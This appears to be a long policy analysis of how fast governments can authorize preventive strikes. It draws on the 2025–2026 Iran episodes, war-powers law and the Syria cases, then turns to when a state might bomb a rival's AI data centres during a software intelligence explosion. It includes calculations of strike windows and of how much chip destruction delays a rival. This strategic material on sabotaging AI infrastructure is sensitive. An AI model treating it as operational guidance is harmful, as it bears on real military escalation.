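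Israel's Channel 12 reported that the Israeli army had prepared several times in a few weeks for American attacks that Trump then did not order. Military censorship prevented the channel from saying how many times (Weiss 2026, *Trump repeatedly backed out of Iran strikes despite Israeli military preparations*). On 19 November Trump said he was "not rushing into a decision" and would see what happened after the new year (Ravid 2026, *Trump to Axios*). The same day, the Senate narrowly rejected a resolution to end hostilities that Congress had not approved.

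At the end of November, a regional security official said that Israel had been "a step away" from attacking Iran alone. Netanyahu had asked for American help against any counterattack, and the Trump administration discouraged him. Netanyahu's office called the story "fake news", according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week after US objected*. Netanyahu had lost his parliamentary majority in October, and Trump said Israel should have a new government before it attacked.

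| Date in 2026 | Planned attack | How close it came | Reported reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | American | expected that night, no order | cancelled executions, too few forces, allies' objections |
| By 8 June | Israeli | jets waiting | American pressure |
| 11 June | American | three hours | a reported deal |
| 1 August | American and Israeli | "all set to go", by Trump's account | requests from Gulf states and, he said, Iran |
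| Early November | American | forces preparing, no order | more time for talks |
| Late November | Israeli | "a step away", which Israel denies | no American support |

The intervals were short because most of these attacks would have resumed or continued a war, so Trump did not have to decide whether to start one. The intervals show how quickly an order can take effect, or a president can withdraw it, when his forces are already fighting or have only recently stopped.

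### What it costs to stay ready

Keeping forces near one target leaves a country with fewer to use elsewhere. The American carriers that might have supported a strike on Iran in January were committed to Venezuela and Asia. In November another carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt, and an amphibious assault ship were heading from Asia to the Middle East. At the end of that month Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, was still under instructions to stay at heightened readiness, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says he doesn’t support an Israeli strike on Iran*.

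Putting forces in place also warns the target. In January Iran noticed American movements, concluded that a strike looked imminent and contacted Washington. A text message from Araghchi to Witkoff helped defuse the crisis. In October the evacuation of American embassies led some observers to expect new strikes, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 240*. By December Iran's chief of staff was threatening to destroy the region's oil terminals if anyone attacked Iranian energy plants, IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'* reported.

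Such warnings rarely reveal the date of an attack. In February, Khamenei still met his officials above ground in daylight, even though the United States had assembled its largest force in the region since 2003. Repeated false alarms might make the next attack harder to recognise. But a target that expects an attack sooner or later can use the time to protect what matters most. According to a November Ynet analysis, Iran had begun moving some nuclear and missile production to more secure sites. The analysis was relayed by tuzarapost (2026), a newsletter that mostly repeats other outlets' reports, in *President Trump Just Got Handed a Warning from Israel*. Inspectors still could not establish where Iran's highly enriched uranium was, and until somebody found it, even aircraft that could attack within hours could not target it.

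## Legal and parliamentary authorization, 1973 to 2026: how much it slows a strike

Trump did not wait for Congress to vote before attacking Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Both houses passed a resolution against the second war 115 days after it began, but he ignored the resolution. In 2013 President Barack Obama asked Congress to approve a strike on Syria that he said he could order himself, and he never carried out the strike. The law hardly changed between the two presidencies, so the delay must have depended largely on how each president chose to use the law.

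### What American law requires

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare and fund wars, and makes the president commander in chief. In 1973, after the Vietnam War turned many members against presidents waging war on their own, Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* over President Richard Nixon's veto. Under the resolution, a president may send forces into hostilities in three circumstances: a declaration of war, a specific authorization by law, or an attack on the United States or its forces. In a preventive strike the enemy has not attacked, so on this reading the president always needs Congress to vote first.

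Presidents have not accepted that list as a limit. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2018), which advises the executive branch on the law, set out a looser test in *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities*. The president must reasonably conclude that force serves important national interests, and the expected fighting must fall short of "war in the constitutional sense". The office usually takes that phrase to mean a long and substantial engagement that exposes American troops to significant risk.

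The test stops few air strikes. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, told a Brookings session that the list of recognised national interests has grown so long that the first condition rules out little. *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (Anderson 2026) shows how loose the second has become. In a December 2025 opinion on capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the office used American casualties in Vietnam and Iraq as reference points for what counts as a war. A president who attacks a weaker country from the air can nearly always promise to stay below that level.

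A strike on a nuclear-armed rival would be much harder to justify under the test, because retaliation could kill far more Americans than either war did. A president might then claim a broader power of self-defence. Anderson points out that the executive's legal views bind a president only as much as he wants them to.

The Resolution also requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them within 60 days of that report unless Congress approves. He can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) notes that the text expressly grants the president no new authority, though some people read the time limit as permission to fight for 60 days for any reason. Under either reading,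 a one-night raid would end long before the deadline.

Congress can't easily stop an attack in time either. Under the Resolution's fast procedure, a committee has 15 days to report a measure ordering withdrawal, and the full chamber has three more to vote. The other chamber then has the same 18 days, so the process can take 36 days even when both agree. In February 2026, American forces attacked less than ten hours after the final order.

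The fast procedure also relies on a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the president. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling cast serious doubt on whether such a resolution can bind him. A joint resolution would have the force of law, but the president can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him.

Congress can approve force quickly when it wants to. It did so three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 it took about three weeks to approve President George W. Bush's request for authority to invade Iraq, a preventive war. The invasion began more than five months after the vote.

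### Israel, Britain and China

Israel's Basic Law on the government, which has constitutional rank, allows the state to start a war only if the government decides to. The Knesset does not vote beforehand, but the prime minister must notify it as soon as possible. An April 2018 amendment extended the rule to operations that would almost certainly lead to war, and let the government delegate the decision to a smaller committee of ministers. It also let the prime minister and defence minister decide alone in extreme circumstances, but the Knesset repealed that provision that July.

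The quickest lawful route is therefore a meeting of a few ministers, which can take as little as an evening. Israeli media reported that the security cabinet approved the June 2025 attack on Iran only hours before it began. A decision takes much longer when ministers disagree, as it did under Begin and Olmert.

A British prime minister can use force under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name. Since the Commons voted on the Iraq war in 2003, a custom has developed that members should have a chance to debate military action before it starts. The government acknowledged this custom in 2011 but made an exception for emergencies, and no statute enforces it.

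China's constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to decide on war and peace. In practice the Communist Party controls the armed forces through its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 without declaring war. No known rule would make Xi wait for an open vote, so formal authorization would probably delay a strike very little. Outsiders know much less about how long he and other party leaders would argue in private. His power over them might speed up a decision, or it might make officials slow to bring him uncertain intelligence.

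### Syria in 2013, 2017 and 2018

The American and British responses to chemical attacks in Syria come closest to a natural experiment on how a legislative vote affects a strike. According to the American government, Assad's forces used chemical weapons in 2013, 2017 and 2018. Legislators had a say before the strike planned in 2013, but not before the strikes of 2017 and 2018. All three were meant mainly to punish Assad and deter him from using chemical weapons again, so there was no date after which they would have been useless. These cases can show how much time a procedure takes, but not how leaders would treat that procedure if they were about to miss their chance to strike.

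On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron recalled the House of Commons from its summer break, and on 29 August it rejected his motion on military action by 285 votes to 272. Even if the motion had passed, he could not have ordered a strike yet, because he had promised a second vote after UN inspectors reported. Cameron said at once that Britain would not take part in a strike.

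Two days later Obama announced he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. He said he had the authority to act without it, and that his top general had told him the attack would work just as well in a week or a month. Congress was not due back until 9 September, and Obama did not call it back early. By then the House looked likely to refuse him. After Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons, Obama asked congressional leaders on 10 September to postpone the vote. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan four days later, and neither the full House nor the full Senate ever voted on the strike.

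After a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, Trump ordered a strike without seeking authorization, and American ships fired dozens of missiles at the airfield the Syrian aircraft had flown from. In 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three chemical-weapons sites six days after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Prime Minister Theresa May joined without a vote while the Commons was on its Easter break, and defended her decision there afterwards.

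| | 2013 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 21 August | 4 April | 7 April |
| Legislature consulted beforehand | Commons, then Congress | none | none |
| Outcome | no strike, agreement on disarmament | American strike | American, British and French strike |
| Time from the chemical attack to the outcome | 24 days | just under 3 days | 6 days |

The votes do not explain the whole difference. Obama was considering a broader attack than Trump's raid on a single airfield. UN inspectors were in Damascus until 31 August 2013, and Britain and the United States were more wary of another Middle Eastern war in 2013 than they were a few years later. However, the later strikes came more quickly even though Russian forces had moved into Syria by 2017, so that American officers had to plan around them and the strikes risked a clash with a nuclear power.

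Legal doctrine doesn't explain the contrast either. Goldsmith (2018), in *The New OLC Opinion on Syria*, finds that the opinion defending Trump's 2018 strike followed straightforwardly from opinions written under Obama. Obama went to war in Libya in 2011 without a vote in Congress, and when the 60 days ran out, his administration argued that its limited air campaign did not amount to "hostilities". He probably turned to Congress over Syria because he had doubts about the strike and, after Cameron's defeat, wanted others to share the responsibility.

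Even so, Obama could not fully control the consequences of asking Congress. The request added at least ten days, from his announcement to the postponed vote, which gave Russia time to make its offer. In Britain the Commons voted quickly, eight days after the attack, but it refused. A government in a hurry may therefore worry more about losing a vote than about how long it takes.

The legal review in 2018 caused no visible delay. The Office of Legal Counsel gave its advice before the strike and published its written opinion 48 days afterwards.

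### Congress and the Iran strikes

The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) cites the president's own constitutional powers and the collective self-defence of Israel as the official basis for the June 2025 raid. The Senate voted on a resolution against further strikes on 27 June, six days after the raid and after a ceasefire had taken hold. It failed by 47 votes to 53, according to NTD's *Senate Rejects War Powers Resolution That Sought to Limit Trump's Authority* (2025).

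When Trump attacked Iran in 2026, both houses of Congress had already scheduled debates on whether to do so. There is no evidence that he chose the date to avoid them, and the chance to kill Khamenei explains the timing better. But a scheduled vote gives any leader who expects to lose it a reason to strike beforehand, so a legislature that tries to delay a strike this way could cause it to happen sooner.

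Trump sent Congress the 48-hour report on 2 March, the third day of the war. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, issued a fuller justification on 21 April, 52 days after the first strikes (Zagaris, *State Department Belatedly Issues Memo Regarding Attack on Iran*, 2026). He argued that the United States had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025 (Jewish Insider, *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request*, 2026). This matters because a state already in an armed conflict does not have to show that each new strike responds to an imminent attack. A government that wanted to bomb the data centres of a country it was at peace with could not use this argument.

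The votes in Congress moved slowly against the war:

| Date in 2026 | Days after the attack | Chamber | For and against limiting the war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 4 | Senate | 47–53 | failed |
| 5 March | 5 | House | 212–219 | failed |
| 16 April | 47 | House | 213–214 | failed |
| 30 April | 61 | Senate | 47–50 | failed |
| mid-May | about 75 | House | 212–212 | failed on a tie |
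| 19 May | 80 | Senate | 50–47 | advanced, then stalled |
| early June | about 95 | House | 215–208 | passed |
| 23 June | 115 | Senate | 50–48 | passed |
| 23 July | 145 | House | 214–208 | passed |
| 23 July | 145 | Senate | 47–49 | failed |
| 24 September | 208 | Senate | 49–50 | failed |
| 19 November | 264 | Senate | 48–51 | failed |

JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026) reports that the two votes in March went mostly along party lines. The 60-day deadline gave some members a reason to change sides. Anderson's *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (2026) reports that Susan Collins, a Republican senator, switched on 30 April, explicitly because Trump had passed the deadline. Brian Fitzpatrick, one of four Republicans who helped pass the House resolution in June, gave the same reason in Jewish Insider's *House passes war powers resolution to block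 military action against Iran* (2026). He said that after 60 days the only choices were to follow the law or change it, and that Congress should debate and vote on the war.

On 23 June the Senate, on its tenth attempt to stop the war, approved the House's resolution (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It was a concurrent resolution, so Trump did not have to sign it, and he disregarded it (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*). A day later, after Trump had berated Republican senators at a lunch, the Senate failed to advance a similar measure. When fighting resumed in July, the House voted against the war again but the Senate did not (Kim, Main and Rimmer, 2026, *House rebukes Trump in vote to restrict his Iran war powers*).

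The Republicans then lost heavily in the November midterm elections, and voters named the war among their top concerns. The Senate still rejected the next resolution. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported an earlier one, voted against it. He told CBS News (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*) that it was "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made that statement. The Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January 2027, are considering cutting off money for the war instead.

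### A brake on starting, or only on continuing

People who think authorization significantly slows strikes can cite Obama and Cameron in 2013 and the months Begin and Olmert spent seeking their ministers' approval. They can also argue that consultation makes a planned strike harder to keep secret. In 2013 the public debate gave Syria more than a week's warning, and Damascus residents told reporters that the army was clearing out its headquarters. If a legislature openly debated bombing a rival's AI project, the rival would have time to copy its models elsewhere. Fear of political damage may also deter a leader before any vote, though the records of 2025 and 2026 show little sign of it. In both years, Trump attacked despite warnings about oil prices and a long war.

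The record since 2017 better fits the view that leaders who want speed go around the legislature. Trump did so in 2017, 2018, 2025 and 2026, and May did so in 2018. Presidents did so long before then, too. The Office of Legal Counsel counts more than eighty reports of hostilities that presidents sent Congress between 1973 and 2018 without relying on any statute. *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, published in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, on the day the 2026 war began, noted that courts have never set limits on presidents in this area. Congress and the public have occasionally forced a president to stop, as in Vietnam, Lebanon and Somalia, but usually only after a disaster.

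Lawyers disagree about how well the rules limit even the length of a war. On 1 May 2026, when the 60-day limit ran out, Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April. American ships were still blockading Iran and had fired on an Iranian vessel on 19 April. Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, called the claim implausible in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) and said the 60-day count had never stopped.

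Anderson agrees that the argument is weak but thinks it matters that Trump made it at all. He says presidents take care to appear compliant, and adjust the pace and scope of operations to maintain that appearance. They do this partly because a court might one day intervene, and partly because they need Congress to fund the operations. The administration was expected to ask for nearly $100 billion for the war. That pressure grows with time, but Anderson concedes that nothing would have stopped Trump from resuming major combat the next day.

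He also thinks the law makes some operations easier to order than others. The June 2025 raid caused relatively little controversy because it was short and aimed at a few nuclear sites. If he is right, American rules slow a long campaign much more than a single air raid, and most preventive strikes have been single raids. The rules would do more to slow an attacker that expected to bomb a rival's data centres repeatedly as the rival rebuilt them.

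Authorization adds a lot of time when the leader wants others to share the decision, or when the people who must approve it can remove him, as in an Israeli coalition. It adds almost none for an American president who has made up his mind. At a minimum, he probably has to wait for his lawyers, but they have usually finished before the forces are ready.

### Delay as a check on error

Many defenders of authorization want it to cause delay. Congress wrote in 1973 that it wanted the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president to apply before American forces went into hostilities. After the 2025 raid, Senator Tim Kaine, who sponsored many of the Iran resolutions, also said the country should not go to war "on the judgment of a single person", according to Roll Call's *Senate blocks war powers resolution in near-party-line vote* (2025).

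Their best example is Syria in 2013. The delay led to an agreement under which Syria gave up its declared chemical stocks, which was probably more than a strike would have destroyed. But Assad had kept or remade some sarin, and he used it in 2017. The 2026 war is another example, because members of Congress would have had good reason to question Trump's assumption that Iran would give in before closing the Strait of Hormuz.

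Legislators do not reliably catch mistakes when they vote, though. In 2002 Congress had three weeks to examine the case for invading Iraq and approved it by large margins, based on intelligence that turned out to be wrong. Legislators mostly see what the executive shows them. Some Republicans also argue that open opposition weakens a president in negotiations. Representative Mike Lawler said the June 2026 vote would encourage Iran to drag out the talks.

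Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the strike window it uses. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it has misread a rival's programme. Two weeks of debate would cut that to 10 per cent, but would add 5 percentage points to the chance of acting too late against a real threat. The debate is then worthwhile unless acting too late is more than twice as bad as a mistaken strike. If the window is so short that the same two weeks add 50 points, the debate is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike is more than five times as bad as acting too late, which it might be against a nuclear-armed rival.

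Legislators could hold part of the debate before a crisis, just as military staffs write plans in advance. They could settle which kinds of threat would justify a strike and what evidence they would want, leaving only the facts to check in a crisis. The rival would learn something from such a debate, and members would be judging a danger nobody had yet seen. But very little of their deliberation would then use up the time available for a strike.

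## How long an AI takeoff might last, and when the clock would start

A cabinet can deliberate only while the target is still worth hitting. At Osirak and al-Kibar, leaders could estimate how long they had from signs such as fuel deliveries and cooling pipes. For a rival's AI project, they would have to estimate how fast a takeoff would go, and serious opinion ranges from a takeoff lasting a few months to no takeoff at all.

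### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs by how long they would last. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, governments could try out new institutions, train experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, lasting months or years, they could respond, but mostly with systems they already had. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late. Any government response would have to be very simple or planned beforehand.

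Even the eight or so days that Trump took in June 2025 would be too long for most fast takeoffs, while every strike on Iraq, Syria or Iran would have fitted easily into a slow takeoff. A government's speed therefore matters most in a moderate takeoff, which is roughly what most current models predict, if they predict one at all.

### What current models predict

Most of these models are about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods used to build their successors while the number of chips stays roughly the same. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can start using a better AI system for research almost immediately.

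*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research institute Forethought, models how fast AI would improve once it could do all AI research. The result depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden thought it about 60 per cent likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that more than ten years would.

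Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a more explicit timetable. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and c is a constant. The formula assumes that AI does all the research and that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. If λ is larger than β, the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates.

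Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from historical data on three subfields of AI. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's pace, what is now a year's progress takes 5.2 weeks.

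The same numbers give the path in between:

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Pace of progress | Computing power needed for the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.7 times | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 2.9 times | 6% |
| 6 | 15 | 5 times | 1.6% |
| 9 | 17 | 11 times | 0.2% |

In this model, the pace of AI progress takes a year to triple and then nearly quadruples in less than five months. For most of the takeoff, an outside observer would see AI improving somewhat faster than usual. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence would use up most of the 17 months.

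The 17 months begin when AI has fully automated AI research, which had not happened by November 2026. The length depends heavily on λ and β. If the gap between them were half as large, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. If β were larger than λ, progress would fade, and the uncertainty ranges for two of the three subfields include that possibility. Chan and colleagues warn that their data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they credit to software may have come from more chips. But most such estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, so the true acceleration could be faster.

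The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence within about a year. The group's later forecasts first moved the starting date later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group moved its dates slightly closer again in August, and titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A government that had planned around the December 2025 forecast would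 have found, less than a year later, that it might have about two years less than it thought.

### Why it might be slower

Computing power is the most serious potential bottleneck. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better prediction methods might ease the shortage.

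Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a company that trained each generation from scratch could produce at most about four a year, however quickly its AI generated ideas. The company might avoid that limit by repeatedly improving the same model, but it is unclear how much improvement this would allow. Toby Ord examines such dynamics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

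Tasks that only people can do might slow everything else down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic finding that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input. If a session lasts 100 minutes and Claude works for 20 of them, doubling its speed saves only 10 minutes. Removing the human steps would save 80 minutes and make the session five times as fast. Companies can run many sessions at once, so the waiting slows them less than this example suggests. Still, progress might speed up suddenly when a company stops asking people to approve each step.

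Other sceptics accept that AI might become very capable quickly but doubt that the world would change as fast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the objection that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Someone with that view could still expect a takeoff several times longer than the one Chan and colleagues calculate.

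### How a four-month lead could grow

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis titled "Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months", by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anybody can download and run an open model. This gap is only a rough guide to how far a rival country is behind, because its best models may not be open and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

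Suppose, though, that a leader and a follower are four months apart and both improve at today's pace, until the leader's AI suddenly makes its research ten times faster. The follower reaches the same point four months later. By then the leader has made what would be 40 months of progress at today's pace, so its lead has grown from four months of progress to 40, even though the follower is still only four months behind on the calendar.

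If the follower's research also becomes ten times faster, the lead stays at 40 months of progress. If the follower lacks the chips to speed up, then a year after the leader's breakthrough the leader will have made 120 months of progress and the follower 12, and the lead will be 112 months, more than nine years.

The example exaggerates the leader's advantage by assuming a sudden tenfold jump. If both sides instead follow the gradual path that Chan and colleagues calculate, with the follower four months behind, the leader is about 20 months of progress ahead when its research reaches roughly ten times the original pace. The example also assumes that the follower doesn't steal the leader's models or learn from its products and publications. A successful theft could close most of the gap within days, and would be much less dangerous than bombing. A lead in AI capability also may not bring an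 equal lead in weapons.

### How far automation had got by November 2026

Anthropic grades its research tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request and people supervise and approve the result. By November Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic merged. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI labour for each human workday. People still set the overall direction of research at these companies, and Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company had measured.

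Such figures show how much work AI does, but AI could write ten times as much code without making research ten times faster. The best evidence on actual progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

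That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If the company was progressing only twice as fast, either the staff overestimated the benefit or most of the work they sped up was not what limited progress.

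METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

An acceleration like this could still stop by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems alone can keep speeding up AI progress, without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The paper treats this as separate from full automation, because AI could do all the research and still run into diminishing returns.

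Citing that work, Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's later findings do not show that anyone has crossed that threshold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but training compute may still have been growing at its usual rate. Nobody has tested whether progress would keep speeding up if training compute stopped growing.

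The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. He added that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Such a large underestimate by a well-informed forecaster is a reason to distrust the slower forecasts, though one year of data from one company is not much to extrapolate from.

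### Three possible ends to the strike window

For an AI project, the last useful date for a strike depends on what the attacker is trying to prevent.

An attacker that wants to prevent *superhuman research ability* has to strike before the rival's AI can outperform human researchers, because progress might then become too fast to follow. The window is probably shorter than it would be for preventing a military advantage. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect that between 2027 and 2028, AI will develop its own successors without any human involvement. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after METR published its findings. Companies often miss such targets, and an automated researcher might at first be no better than a human one, so the window could be years longer.

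An attacker that fears only a *usable military advantage* may have more time, because the rival would still have to turn its AI's ideas into working weapons. Building a missile defence or a means of finding submarines could take years. Cyber weapons, however, need no factory. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at hacking long before it is superhuman at most other things, and that a state might turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one. The time to strike before a rival gains such a lead might therefore run out before AI research is fully automated.

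The last possible end comes when *destroying data centres no longer helps*. Copying the models to a secret site, which could take hours, would not bring the rival to that point. The copies would still need chips to run on, and running millions of them as AI researchers would take a great many. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. For some time, then, an attacker could slow a project considerably by destroying most of its chips, even if every model survived.

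That becomes less true as software improves. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality can be read as halving the computing power that a given task requires. Suppose an attack destroys 90 per cent of a rival's chips. At the start of the takeoff, that leaves a tenth of the original research capacity. After about 11 months, software has improved tenfold, and the surviving tenth can do as much as all the chips could at the start. If the attack destroyed 99 per cent, the surviving chips would reach that point after nearly 16 months, and if it destroyed 99.9 per cent, after about 17 and a half. Cutting the number of surviving chips tenfold therefore extends the window by almost five months the first time and by less than two the next.

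These dates are very approximate, because Chan and colleagues were not modelling attacks and left out computing bottlenecks. If experiments do need ever more chips, data centres would stay worth attacking for much longer. An attack after 11 months would still slow the rival down, but it could no longer set the project back to where it was when full automation began.

The three ends could also come in a different order. If a rival had many hidden chips, bombing its data centres could become pointless before its AI was superhuman at anything. A government would have to decide which danger it was trying to prevent before it could work out its deadline, and ministers who feared different dangers would disagree about how long they had.

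### When the window opens

The first detectable sign of the Syrian reactor was a building that American analysts could not identify, whereas AI companies announce their plans. By September 2026, OpenAI had set a date on its website for an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic had reported on its own site that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. If such statements count as warning, the window was already open by then, and foreign governments may already be partway through their recognition time.

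Rivals might also mistake a company's plans for a government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power. Even if the US government truthfully said it had no programme to build superintelligence, its rivals might not believe it.

However, company statements are weak evidence of a project's progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, so it had a commercial reason to sound advanced, but it also had reasons to sound cautious. In a public report in August, it said the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version had a central estimate just below twofold and said a higher figure was plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating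 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public version to have understated the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a company and its invited reviewers can still disagree months later about whether it has crossed a threshold, a foreign government is unlikely to work this out from press releases.

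A rival could also watch construction sites, power supplies, recruitment and the models that companies release. None of these would necessarily show that a takeoff had started. Companies use their best systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. The analyst Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the recent acceleration shows up only when one counts models that companies have not released. Pistillo and colleagues think that even American policymakers cannot see how far automation has gone, because companies report on it voluntarily, irregularly and by their own measures. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that outsiders have difficulty judging the pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)

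A state with good spies would know more, and might learn much of what METR learned by stealing benchmark results for unreleased models. A state with advanced AI companies of its own could also guess at the leader's situation from what its own researchers could do, so China might recognise an American takeoff sooner than a country with no such companies. But the guess would be least reliable if the leader had discovered something that nobody else had.

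METR's investigation gives a rough idea of how long it might take to recognize a takeoff. Anthropic's progress sped up from about October 2025, and METR published its estimate some 13 months later, on 5 November 2026. The investigation itself took eleven weeks, even with Anthropic's cooperation. Foreign intelligence services might be faster, because they would start looking earlier and would not wait to publish, or slower, because the company would not give them access.

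If outsiders again needed 13 months to be sure, and the takeoff followed the path that Chan and colleagues calculate, research would by then be running about three times as fast as at the start. About four months later, it would be running ten times as fast as at the start. A government that acted on public statements instead could start preparing to attack a year or more earlier, but the takeoff might never happen.

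## The arguments since 2025 over whether a state could act in time against a rival's AI project

Most of the debate since March 2025 responds to MAIM, the claim by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Critics doubt that a government would see the danger early enough, believe what it saw, or dare to attack a country with nuclear weapons.

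### Why a state might act early enough

A rival might secretly spoil a training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model) or destroy the data centre where it runs. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such sabotage is relatively easy. They also think states already deter one another in this way, whether or not any government has adopted it as a policy.

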